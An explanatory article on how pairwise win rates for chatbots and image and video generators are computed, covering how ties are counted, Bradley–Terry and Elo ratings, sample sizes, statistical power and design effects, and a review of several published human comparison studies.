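# Pairwise win rates for generative models: how judges, sample sizes and prompts change the reported percentages

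## How a head-to-head win rate is produced

A pairwise win rate is the percentage of direct comparisons that one AI model wins against another. For each of many prompts, both models produce an output and a judge picks the better one. Developers and public leaderboards use win rates to rank chatbots, image generators and video generators, whose outputs can rarely be checked against a single correct answer.

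Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, chose comparisons over scores for their public voting site because it is hard to set one grading rubric for a large crowd of strangers. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models*, add that scores for single videos tend to be noisy and to differ between raters. Of the 89 papers on video generation they surveyed, 44 relied on automatic metrics alone. Nearly 70% of the studies with human raters used comparisons.

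### From prompts to a tally

A head-to-head comparison starts with prompts. For *Movie Gen* (2024), a paper on Meta's video generator, the researchers assembled 1,003 prompts covering human activity, animals, scenery, physics and unusual subjects, and tagged each for how much motion it called for. For *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI took tasks from the work of professionals in 44 occupations and published 220 of them. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, lets visitors type whatever prompts they like.

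Each model then produces an output for every prompt. This should be the first output it makes, not the best of several, but that can be hard to ensure with a rival's system. When Meta compared its model with OpenAI's Sora video generator, it could only get the Sora videos that OpenAI had released, which were probably the best of a larger batch. To make the comparison fairer, Meta's researchers chose one of five videos from their own model for each prompt.

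Next the organisers hide the names. Arena reveals them only after the vote, and according to its *FAQ*, votes cast once the names are visible do not count towards the rankings. Even with the names hidden, a model's style can still identify it. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but did not change the style, and noticed that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. With video, differences in resolution and frame shape can also sway raters, so Meta's team scaled its videos down to match each competitor's.

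Software then assigns the two outputs to left and right, or first and second, at random. Judges can favour one position regardless of what appears there, a tendency known as position bias. Some studies guard against it with an order swap, in which the judge sees every pair twice, with the positions exchanged the second time.

The judge's answer to a question is recorded as a win, a tie or a loss. One recorded result may combine several people's answers. Meta used the majority answer of three raters for most questions, and of six for realism and beauty, which it considered more subjective. Patwardhan and colleagues had each model attempt each task three times and gave each attempt to three graders, making nine comparisons per task. There are several ways to turn the tally into a percentage.

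### Who judges, and what they answer

A rater is a person who judges comparisons. Crowd raters may be volunteers, like Arena's visitors, or paid workers from an online marketplace. Zhang and colleagues paid theirs five cents a task. Most of the video papers they surveyed instead relied on people the researchers had recruited themselves, often with no training. Expert raters are slower and more expensive. In the OpenAI study, people from the relevant occupation compared the deliverables, and each comparison took over an hour on average.

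A model judge is an AI model that takes the rater's place. It receives the prompt, both outputs and written instructions, and returns a verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) contains early templates for this, some for comparing two answers and others for scoring a single answer from 1 to 10. The instructions have since become more specific. In *WorkFactory* (2026), the judge must not guess which model made a submission or favour one for its position. It may return a tie only when the two submissions are equivalent overall or the evidence cannot support a preference, and not merely because they have different strengths. This rule probably lowers the number of ties and any percentage that counts them.

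Judging generated images or videos requires a multimodal judge, which can take them as input. The judge in *Omni-Judge* (2026) takes in video with sound. It uses nine separate prompts, each about one quality, such as whether the sound fits the picture, to mirror the form used by the study's human raters. This judge scores single videos, but a multimodal judge can also compare two.

Raters can be asked a broad question or a narrow one. Zhang and colleagues asked raters which video they preferred, and separately asked them to compare the videos on six qualities, including how closely each matched the prompt and how natural its motion was. The answers can favor different models. Meta reported its results as net win rates, the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses. Against Kling 1.5, a competing model, its model scored +13.5 on consistency between frames and −10.0 on whether the video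 contained enough motion. On overall quality it scored +3.9, which Meta considered on par.

### One set of votes, five figures

Suppose model A wins 45 of 100 comparisons with model B, ties 30 and loses 25. There are at least five ways to report this. The right-hand column gives the figure each model would get if the two were exactly equal and still tied 30 times.

| Figure | Calculation for A | A | B | If equal |
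|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive win rate | 45 ÷ (45 + 25) | 64.3% | 35.7% | 50% |
| Half-credit win rate | (45 + 15) ÷ 100 | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Wins only | 45 ÷ 100 | 45% | 25% | 35% |
| Wins or ties | (45 + 30) ÷ 100 | 75% | 55% | 65% |
| Net win rate | 45 − 25 | +20 points | −20 points | 0 |

The decisive win rate excludes ties, so it measures which model judges prefer when they have a preference. Some evidence suggests that ties carry little information about the models. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, studied three sets of Arena votes in which 30–40% were draws. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones, while the closeness of the two models' ratings hardly mattered. However, a decisive win rate can make a tiny difference look large. Seven wins, three losses and 90 ties give a rate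 of 70%, even though the judges had a preference in only 10 of the 100 comparisons.

Under the half-credit rule, the same lopsided case comes to 52%. Each tie counts as half a win for both sides, so the two models' figures always add up to 100% and move towards 50% as the share of ties grows. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) scores comparisons this way, as 1, 0.5 or 0. The net win rate that Meta prefers gives the same information on a scale from −100 to 100. Halving it and adding 50 gives the half-credit figure, so +20 becomes 60%. The net win rate is appealing because zero means the models are level and the sign shows which is ahead.

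Counting only wins is a strict measure, useful when only a visible improvement would justify switching models. It works best when the losses are reported too, because readers can then calculate the other measures. In a side test of two systems that write captions for video, Meta reported that raters preferred one system's captions 67% of the time and the other's 15%, which leaves 18% for neither. Those figures give a decisive win rate of 81.7%, a half-credit rate of 76% and a net of +52.

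Counting ties as wins makes sense when the opponent is a standard to be met. Patwardhan and colleagues compared AI output with work by human professionals, and an employer may well be content with AI work that is equally good. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) applies the same rule to money. An AI deliverable that ties with the expert's earns the task's full dollar value, and one that loses earns nothing, even if it had some use. The researchers describe this all-or-nothing rule as conservative about partial credit, but it is generous about ties. In the worked example, both models score above 50% when ties count as wins, including the one that lost.

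A combined rate of wins and ties is easily misreported as a win rate. The best model in the OpenAI study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with the professionals. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* printed the same number as the share of times the AI "did better than an industry expert". The experts won the other 52.4% of the comparisons outright, and the AI's outright wins were an unstated part of the 47.6%.

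A 60% win rate from one study can't be compared directly with a 60% from another, partly because studies count ties differently. If 30 of 100 comparisons are ties, a 60% rate means 45 wins and 25 losses when ties count as half a win, 60 wins and 10 losses when only wins count, and 30 wins and 40 losses when ties count as wins. In the last case, the model lost more often than it won. Even studies with the same tie rule may differ in their judges, question, prompts and opponent, or in how the operators ran the model. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points just by instructing it to check its own work and formatting. Win rates also have sampling error, which depends on the number of comparisons.

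### One baseline or every pair

An evaluation of more than two models needs a rule for which pairs to compare. Comparing every model with one fixed opponent, the baseline, takes fewer comparisons, while comparing all pairs is more thorough. For *n* models, all pairs means *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairings per prompt, or ten for five models and 231 for 22. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did both with 22 language models and 750 prompts. For each model judge, using one baseline took 16,500 comparisons and comparing all pairs took 173,250.

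Comparing every model with a single baseline, instead of with every other model, loses some information about their ranking, and how much depends on the baseline. The strongest model in that study, OpenAI's o3, beat all the others on roughly 500 of the 750 prompts, and a prompt on which every other model loses doesn't help to rank them. With one of the judges, the ranking obtained with o3 as the baseline had a correlation of 0.82 with the all-pairs ranking (1 would be identical order), while a middling model, Gemma 3 27B, gave 0.96. Very weak baselines also did poorly, because a prompt on which every other model wins doesn't help to rank them either. Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore recommend a mediocre baseline for leaderboards, unless the study has a natural one, such as the human professionals in the OpenAI study.

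A second difficulty is that a judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found such cycles on about 4% to 8% of prompts when GPT-4-Turbo judged trios of models, most often when the three were close in quality. The cycles disappeared when results were averaged over all prompts, but the order of the models still changed with the choice of baseline. Comparing every pair of models instead of using a single baseline raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking from 95.0% to 96.4%, a modest gain for so many extra comparisons.

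### From win rates to ratings

Public voting sites add new models and retire old ones, and they compare some pairs far more often than others. A model's raw win rate therefore depends on its opponents. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a model that mostly faces strong opponents will have a lower win rate than an equally good one that mostly faces weak opponents.

The usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model *i* a single strength *s* and assumes that the difference between two strengths fixes the probability of a win:

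P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^(*s*ⱼ − *s*ᵢ))

A program searches for the strength scores that make the observed wins and losses most likely. Beating a strong opponent raises a model's score more than beating a weak one, so it matters much less if some models face harder opponents than others. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding the same number to every score changes nothing. The method assumes that one number per model is enough, which rules out cycles of the kind Xu and colleagues observed. Ties commonly count as half a win and half a loss, though some versions of the method treat a tie as a separate outcome.

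Leaderboards mostly print these scores on the scale of the Elo system, familiar from chess. To convert, multiply *s* by 400 / ln 10, about 174, and add any convenient constant. The formula becomes

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ⱼ − *R*ᵢ)/400))

where *R* is the rating. Chess organisers update ratings after each game, so the result depends on the order of play. Chiang and colleagues started with Elo scores and switched to a Bradley–Terry fit because it gives better statistical estimates.

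LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the announcement of the code behind the site's leaderboards, includes an example ranking with gemini-2.5-pro first at 1,124 points and gemini-2.5-flash tenth at 1,061. To convert the 63-point gap to a win rate, divide it by 400, which gives about 0.157. Since 10^(−0.157) is about 0.70, gemini-2.5-pro's expected win rate against gemini-2.5-flash is 1/1.70, or 59%.

The way ties are counted also changes the lead in points. In the worked example, A's decisive win rate of 64.3% converts to a lead of 102 points, and its half-credit rate of 60% converts to a lead of 70.

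### What the percentage leaves out

A model that narrowly wins 60 comparisons and badly loses 40 has a win rate of 60%, because a win rate ignores the size of each preference. Some studies do collect this information. Raters in *TV2TV* (2025), a paper on video generation, could call the left or right video significantly or marginally better, and NVIDIA's comparison tool offers annotators both "strongly prefer" and "prefer". Don-Yehiya and colleagues had their model judges use five grades, from a clear loss to a clear win, but had to collapse them to three to compute a win rate.

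The percentage also doesn't measure whether either output was good. Arena has long given voters a "both are bad" button as well as one for a tie. If an analyst counts both buttons as ties, two excellent answers and two useless ones have the same effect on the result.

A win rate based only on decisive votes, those that pick a winner, can miss changes in how voters judge the models. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed 1.26 million Arena votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%, but the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat throughout 2024. The rise in "both are bad" votes held within individual voters and after controls for the kind of prompt. Chen and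 colleagues attribute it to voters whose standards rose as better models appeared.

Losses also need careful interpretation. Patwardhan and colleagues took the tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the human professional and asked other experts how bad its work was. The most common answer was "acceptable but subpar", meaning usable but not as good as the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Roughly 3% were "catastrophic", which included failures such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. In another 23%, the new experts thought the model's version was better than the human's.

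## How many comparisons are needed to detect a difference

A model that wins 30 of 50 decisive comparisons has a decisive win rate of 60%. Another 50 prompts would probably give a different figure, perhaps 54% or 66%, even with the same models and the same kind of judge. The figure varies more when there are fewer comparisons, and a lead of ten points can easily be due to chance.

### The error in a single win rate

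The standard error measures how far an observed win rate typically strays from the true one, meaning the rate that an unlimited supply of similar comparisons would give. For *n* independent decisive comparisons and an observed rate *p*, it is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With *p* = 0.6 and *n* = 50, the standard error is 6.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, so it runs from about 46% to 74%. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. This interval includes 50%, so the two models may be equal, but the winner's true rate could also be nearly three quarters. The interval doesn't account for a model judge's systematic mistakes, which extra comparisons don't reduce.

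The sign test assumes that the models are equal, so each decisive comparison is a coin toss. It then calculates the p-value, which is the chance of a result at least as lopsided as the one observed. For 30 wins in 50 the p-value is 20%, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant only below 5%. With 50 comparisons, that takes at least 33 wins, or 66%. If the model's true win rate is 60%, 50 comparisons can show a significant lead only if the observed rate is at least 6 percentage points too high.

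These are textbook methods, but AI developers have often left them out. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) urged them to report a standard error with every test score. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen pool, so an error bar makes sense even for a fixed list of prompts, because the aim is to learn how the model would do on others like them.

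The interval above also relies on a normal approximation, which is less accurate in small samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and found that the intervals were usually too narrow. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. The problem is worst for one-sided results. Ten wins out of ten, for example, give a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which gives 72% to 100% for the same ten wins. For 30 wins in 50, Wilson gives 46% to 72%, almost the same as before. The simulated models had true rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and the approximation works best near 50%, so the problem is smaller for close contests.

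### The sample-size formula

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects a difference of a given size. To find the number of comparisons needed for 90% power, suppose that the true decisive win rate is 50% plus a preference margin δ. Near 50%, the standard error is about 0.5/√*n*. A significant result has to be 1.96 standard errors above 50%. Because the observed rate varies around the true one, the true rate must be another 1.282 standard errors above that threshold if 90% of studies are to clear it. So

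δ = (1.96 + 1.282) × 0.5/√*n*

and solving for *n* gives

*n* = (1.96 + 1.282)²/(4δ²) ≈ 2.63/δ²

The margin is a fraction here, so a 60% win rate means δ = 0.10. Halving the margin quadruples the number of comparisons.

| True decisive win rate | δ | Decisive comparisons for 90% power | Chance of detection with 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.05 | 1,052 | 17% |
| 56% | 0.06 | 731 | 22% |
| 60% | 0.10 | 263 | 52% |
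| 70% | 0.20 | 66 | 98% |

The last column uses the same approximation. Solving the formula for the margin gives the smallest margin that a study can reliably detect, about 1.62/√*n*. For 50 comparisons this is 0.23, so a study of that size can reliably detect a difference only when one model's true win rate is at least about 73%.

The formula gives the number of decisive comparisons needed. If 30% of comparisons end in ties, a study needs about 376 comparisons to get 263 decisive ones. Counting each tie as half a win doesn't change the total, because it lowers the win rate from 60% to 57% but also makes individual results less variable, and the two effects cancel.

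### How large real margins are

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, applied this formula to several collections of human votes. The main ones were Chatbot Arena, where visitors write their own prompts, and MT-Bench, a fixed set of test prompts for chatbots. Pick-a-Pic, which has votes on generated images, and BigCodeArena, whose voters can run the code before choosing, served as checks.

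Lee left out ties and kept the 34 Arena pairs with at least 200 decisive votes. Six of them, or 17.6%, had margins of 0.10 or less. The median margin among the six was 0.072, which takes 506 votes to detect. Lee implies in the introduction that all pairs with margins this small need at least 500 votes, but a pair with a margin of exactly 0.10 needs only 263. The 17.6% share is also uncertain, since its 95% interval would run from about 8% to 34% even if the 34 pairs were independent.

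In the median pair, the better model won 82% of decisive votes, a margin of 0.321, and 26 votes would have been enough to detect the difference. Lee attributes the large margins to selection, arguing that pairs with a clear difference tend to attract more votes. The 17.6% therefore can't be taken as the share of close contests in general. A developer comparing two versions of the same model will probably face smaller margins.

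For images, Lee looked at 5,016 combinations of a prompt and a pair of models, each with at least ten decisive votes. The margin was at most 0.10 in 14.2% of them, and the median margin among these was 0.045. For code, 27 of 66 model pairs (41%) had a margin of at most 0.10, with a median of 0.049, even though voters could see whether the programs worked. By the formula, detecting these median margins takes about 1,300 votes for images and 1,100 for code. Lee reports about 1,600 and 1,364, which fit 95% power rather than the stated 90%.

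The image and code shares are weaker evidence than the Arena figure because ten votes give only a rough estimate of a margin. A model with a true win rate of 70% will win between 40% and 60% of ten votes about a third of the time, and a model equal to its opponent will fall outside that range about as often. The image figures also describe single prompts, so they don't show how often two image generators are close overall.

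Lee treats the results without ties as a best case. Ties made up 11.4% of votes for the median Arena pair and 21.1% for the median close pair. When Lee counted ties as half-votes, the 10th-percentile margin fell from 0.133 to 0.105, and the number of votes Lee says are needed rose from 186 to 300. Much of that rise comes from using the smaller margin in a formula for win-or-lose votes, which does not account for the lower variability of half-votes. The original margin of 0.133 is also puzzling, because Lee's main table gives 0.082 for what should be the same quantity.

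Lee suggests running a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive votes and putting the resulting margin into the formula. In the worked example, a 56% win rate from 50 votes leads to a planned sample of 731 votes. But the interval around that 56% runs from 42% to 70%. If the true rate were 70%, only 66 votes would be needed, and if it were 50%, there would be no difference to detect. It is safer to decide beforehand what difference would matter and use the pilot only to rule out a very large one.

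### Whether curated prompts help

Lee also argues that differences are easier to detect with a curated set of prompts such as MT-Bench than with the open-ended prompts of the Arena, but the study's table of margins suggests the opposite. The numbers in brackets are the votes needed for 90% power.

| Margin among well-sampled pairs | Chatbot Arena (34 pairs) | MT-Bench (15 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.082 (395) | 0.047 (1,175) |
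| 25th percentile | 0.190 (73) | 0.187 (75) |
| Median | 0.321 (26) | 0.285 (32) |
| Share at 0.10 or less | 17.6% | 20.0% |

MT-Bench has a smaller margin than the Arena in every row, and its closest contests need about three times as many votes. But 15 pairs are too few to prove the opposite of Lee's claim. The 95% interval for the 10th-percentile margin runs from 0.007 to 0.230 on MT-Bench and from 0.057 to 0.186 on the Arena.

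Lee also drew random subsamples of 50 votes per pair and measured how many standard errors each result was from 50%. The median was 6.56 on MT-Bench and 3.87 on the Arena. But the number of subsamples suggests that this test used about 146 Arena pairs instead of 34, so it probably compares a different mix of models.

The other evidence is that, for pairs of models in both collections, results varied about 1.5 times as much between prompts on the Arena as on MT-Bench. But nearly every Arena prompt had a single vote per pair, so that variation includes the noise of individual votes. MT-Bench had several votes per question, which average out some of that noise. Besides, with one vote per prompt, the sample-size formula uses the margin, not the variation between prompts. A convincing test would compare the margins of the same model pairs under both sets of prompts, which Lee doesn't report.

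### Choosing where to spend the votes

Lee proves a limit on how much a study can gain by collecting more votes on the kinds of prompt that best separate two models. Suppose prompt type *i* makes up a share *w* of all prompts, has its own margin δ, and receives *N* of the study's *B* votes. Each vote on that type carries information roughly proportional to δ². Lee fixes the average of δ² across types, weighted by *w*, and considers the worst way of spreading the difference among them.

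In the worst case, the whole difference lies in the type with the fewest votes relative to its share, the smallest *N*/*w*. The best protection is to give each type votes in proportion to its share, *N* = *Bw*. No other allocation does better in the worst case by more than a constant factor. The theorem doesn't specify that constant, so a researcher can't use it to calculate exactly how many votes a different allocation would waste.

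When the difference is concentrated in a few types of prompt, Lee shows that a two-stage method can do better. It collects a few votes on every type, keeps the types with the largest apparent margins, and collects the remaining votes there. When Lee replayed existing votes, the method gave no average gain on the Arena and raised average power on MT-Bench only from 6.7% to 8.1%. Both figures are barely above the 5% expected by chance. A significant result on the selected prompts shows that the models differ somewhere, but their overall win rate may still be 50% if one model wins on poems and the other on code.

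### Several votes on the same pair

The formulas so far assume that comparisons are independent, which is false when several raters judge the same two outputs. If five raters compare two images and one shows a hand with six fingers, most of them will notice and vote against it, so their votes provide less evidence than five independent votes would.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how much votes on the same pair of outputs resemble each other. It is 0 when they agree no more than votes on different pairs, and 1 when all raters of a pair always agree. With *m* votes per pair, the variance of the win rate grows by the design effect:

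design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With 50 prompts, five raters per prompt and ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 250 votes are equivalent to 250/2.2, or about 114, independent votes. Treating all 250 as independent would give a 60% win rate an interval of 54% to 66%, but the correct interval is 51% to 69%. Using twenty raters per prompt would bring the total to 1,000 votes, equivalent to only about 149 independent ones. With 50 prompts, the equivalent number can't exceed 50/0.3, or about 167, however many raters are added.

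Taking the majority answer for each prompt leaves 50 independent results, but it changes what the percentage means. If 60% of raters prefer model A on every prompt, a majority of five will pick A 68% of the time.

Lee checked for correlation within prompts on the Arena and found essentially none. That was inevitable, because more than 99.9% of the prompts appeared only once for a given pair of models. The result therefore can't be applied to studies with several raters per pair.

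Prompts can be related to each other too. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested the design effect on mathematics problems generated from templates. The standard deviation of a model's score was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

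With ρ estimated at 0.74 from other questions, the simple formula predicted that the spread would grow by a factor of 2.8. Qiu measured a factor of 3.5, and the prediction came close to this once it also allowed for the limited pool of templates. The data were right-or-wrong answers rather than preferences, but a set of image prompts with ten variations on each of ten scenes would have the same weakness.

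Raters who judge many pairs create another kind of grouping, because each brings the same tastes to every comparison. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, simulated the effect using a statistical model fitted to real ratings of text summaries. They made all the systems equally good, so tests at the 5% level should have reported a difference in 5% of trials. When the same three raters judged all 100 documents, standard tests reported a difference in about 40% of trials. With 60 raters, they still did so in about 8%.

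Steen and Markert suggest two remedies. Researchers can fit a mixed-effects model, which estimates the habits of individual raters and the difficulty of individual documents along with the quality of the systems. Or they can give each group of raters its own block of documents and treat each block's average as a single observation.

Researchers disagree about whether to pay for more raters per prompt or more prompts. Steen and Markert found that, on a fixed budget, one judgment per summary gave more statistical power than repeated judgments of fewer summaries. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) found that many human evaluations in language research were too small, and recommends more workers per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) ran simulations on seven data sets and found it better to collect more ratings on fewer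 items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, especially for metrics that account for how answers are distributed.

Those metrics need several answers per item, while a win rate is a simple average. Because of the design effect, a new prompt therefore adds more precision than another rating of an existing one whenever ρ is above zero. Extra raters make more sense when good prompts are scarce or each output is expensive to produce.

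### Prompts, raters and the luck of generation

A model can also give a good answer to a prompt on one run and a poor one on the next. For *P* prompts, *K* freshly generated pairs of outputs per prompt and *m* different raters per pair, the variance of the win rate is roughly

*V*(prompts)/*P* + *V*(generation)/(*PK*) + *V*(raters)/(*PKm*)

*V*(prompts) reflects how much a model's chance of winning changes from prompt to prompt. *V*(generation) reflects how much it changes between outputs for the same prompt, and *V*(raters) reflects disagreement about the same two outputs. If a few raters make all the judgments, their shared tastes add another term, which shrinks only with more raters.

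In a close contest, the three parts add up to about 0.25. Suppose they are 0.05 for prompts, 0.025 for generation and 0.175 for raters. This matches the example above, because the first two make up 30% of the total. Here is what 250 votes are worth under three designs:

| Design | Equivalent independent votes |
|---|---|
| 50 prompts, one pair of outputs each, five raters per pair | 114 |
| 50 prompts, five pairs of outputs each, one rater per pair | 139 |
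| 250 prompts, one pair of outputs each, one rater per pair | 250 |

Generation may account for more of the variance than these invented numbers suggest. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) compared many pairs of language models on tests with right and wrong answers. Randomness in generation usually contributed more to the error than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, comparing two models question by question could detect a difference of about 8 points. Averaging over many answers to each question reduced this to between 2 and 4 points. Wang cautions that the findings may not carry over to other kinds of evaluation. Human preferences also add disagreement between raters, which these tests don't have.

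Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its choices are, to reduce variation between runs. Doing so can change the model's average score, and it can turn variation between runs into variation between questions, which regenerating answers will not remove. In one of Miller's theoretical examples, setting the temperature to zero tripled the variance between questions.

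### Giving both models the same luck

Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, propose coupled generation, in which both models use the same random numbers. A language model writes by repeatedly calculating a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and drawing one at random. With the same random numbers at each step, both models choose the same token whenever their probabilities are identical. Coupling changes which answers are paired, but each model still produces each possible answer as often as before.

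On tests with right and wrong answers, coupling leaves the expected difference between the models unchanged and usually makes the estimate less noisy. In a comparison of two small Llama models on computer science questions, coupling reduced the number of samples needed for an equally accurate estimate by 40%. For very similar models, the reduction reached 75%.

Coupling the models' random draws can change the win rate itself, however many comparisons the study collects. Suppose every answer is either good or bad, and model A gives a good one 60% of the time and model B 50% of the time. If the draws are separate, A's answer is good while B's is bad in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of cases. If the draws are shared, A's answer is good whenever B's is, and A's is good while B's is bad in only 10% of cases.

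| Random draws | A wins | Tie | A loses | Decisive win rate | Half-credit win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 30% | 50% | 20% | 60% | 55% |
| Shared | 10% | 90% | 0% | 100% | 55% |

Corvelo Benz and colleagues construct a similar case with three models, in which coupling moves one from last place to first. They conclude that a model's apparent advantage may come from the randomness of generation. But their win rate counts only outright wins. If ties count as half a win, that model comes first with or without coupling. The reversal therefore comes at least as much from how they count ties as from the randomness of generation.

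GPT-4o also judged six versions of Llama on 500 questions from Arena users, with ten random seeds. With separate draws, the full 8-billion-parameter model won 38.6% of its comparisons and a compressed 8-bit copy won 38.3%, a statistical tie for first place. With shared draws, the figures were 36.7% and 35.6%, and only the full model ranked first. Ties between the two rose by 24%. The reported margins of error, ±0.2 points, are far too small to include the uncertainty from using only 500 questions, so the ranking may not hold for other prompts.

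Coupling, in which two models share random numbers, is most useful for comparing versions of the same model and has almost no effect when the models are very different. The evaluator needs access to the models' token probabilities, and the method as tested requires a shared vocabulary.

### Many pairs, and results that are not significant

At a 5% significance level, one in 20 tests of equally good models will, on average, find a significant difference by chance. Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared 22 language models, which form 231 pairs. If all 22 were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about 12 significant differences by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 231 pairs, detecting a true 60% win rate then takes about 620 decisive comparisons per pair instead of 263. Steen and Markert used the Tukey adjustment,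 which is designed for comparing every system with every other and is usually less strict.

Researchers can also check whether their significance test works by running it on many pairs of models. Wang compared models that differed only in the random seed used in training, where about 5% of pairs should differ significantly at the 5% level. Wang found more significant differences than expected on the Natural Questions benchmark and fewer on HellaSwag. The excess may not be an error, since an unlucky seed can produce a model that really is worse.

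A non-significant result doesn't show that two models are equal. If a model's true win rate is 55%, a study of 100 comparisons will produce a non-significant result about 83% of the time. Lee recommends reporting both the win rate and the smallest margin the study could have detected, so that readers can tell whether the models are closely matched or the sample was too small.

To claim that two models are practically equal, researchers have to choose in advance the range of win rates they would treat as equal, then show that the whole 95% interval falls within it. If they choose 45% to 55%, even an observed win rate of exactly 50% needs about 385 decisive comparisons for its interval to fit. With 50 comparisons, the interval runs from 36% to 64%.

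## Published human comparisons: sample sizes, ties and agreement between raters

Readers need to know the number of distinct prompts, the number of raters per pair, the question the raters answered and how ties were handled to judge how far to trust a win rate. Published reports often leave out at least one of these, though readers can sometimes work it out from the figures provided.

The table shows the range of published human comparisons, with one main result from each of six reports. *Movie Gen* compares Meta's video generator with its rivals. GDPval, an OpenAI study by Patwardhan and colleagues, compares language models' work with that of human professionals. *TeleBoost* (2026) describes extra training for video generators, and *Motif-Video 2B* (2026) describes a small video generator from the company Motif Technologies. *VISTA* (Do, Wan and colleagues, 2025) tests a system that repeatedly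 rewrites a user's prompt to get a better video. *LogiShot* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a generator that continues a story from an earlier clip.

| Report | Distinct prompts | Raters per pair | Question | Ties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Movie Gen* | 1,003 | 3, or 6 for realism and beauty | Overall quality | Count for neither side | +3.9 net against Kling 1.5 |
| GDPval | 220 tasks | 3 for each of 3 attempts | Better deliverable | Added to wins | 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.1 |
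| Do and colleagues | 50 | 5 | Which video wins | Not offered | 66.4% |
| *Motif-Video 2B* | 40 | Not stated | Match to prompt; visual coherence | Not stated | Rating of 1,026, fifth of eight |
| Guo and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated (20 in all) | Overall preference | Half a win | 73.0% to 76.3% |
| *TeleBoost* | Not stated | Not stated | Overall preference | Left out | 71.2% |

The last four reports print these results without a confidence interval.

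### What the larger samples can show

Meta's *Movie Gen* study used 1,003 prompts, about three times as many as each of two earlier video studies. Its raters also received detailed guidelines and example videos to narrow the meaning of each question. With one majority answer per prompt and no ties, the standard error of a net win rate is about 3.2 percentage points, so a 95% interval extends about 6 points either way. If 30% of the answers were ties, the interval would extend about 5 points either way.

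Assuming the comparison with Kling 1.5 used every prompt, Meta's lead of 3.9 points in overall quality could easily be due to chance. The gaps in consistency between frames and in amount of motion are too large to be chance. Meta released its videos for all the prompts, without picking the best ones, so other developers can repeat the test against their own models.

Majority voting needs its own tie rule because six raters can split three against three. If every rater picks a side and is equally likely to prefer either model, this happens on about 31% of prompts. The choice between counting those prompts as ties and asking a seventh rater can change the result noticeably.

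GDPval has more judgments but fewer prompts, with nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model. If all the comparisons were independent, the 95% confidence interval around Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% would be about 45% to 50%. But results on the same task are correlated, because some tasks suit a model better than others. If the nine comparisons on a task gave no more information than one, the interval would be about 41% to 54%. The true interval lies between these two.

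The tie rule matters about as much. If a tenth of all comparisons were ties, Claude's decisive win rate was about 42%.

Guo and colleagues compared LogiShot with three rival systems by asking 20 people to judge 90 pairs of videos each, 30 per rival. For each pair, raters judged whether the events made sense, whether people and objects stayed the same, and which video they preferred overall. This gave 600 judgments per rival on each question. The pairs came from a set of 800 test cases, but the number of different pairs used is unknown.

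If all 600 judgments were of different pairs, the lowest result, 73.0%, has an interval of about 69% to 77%. If all 20 people saw the same 30 pairs, and votes on the same pair had a correlation of 0.3, the design effect would make the 600 judgments equivalent to about 90 independent ones and widen the interval to about 64% to 82%. LogiShot is ahead either way, but the second design would have tested it on only 30 pairs per rival.

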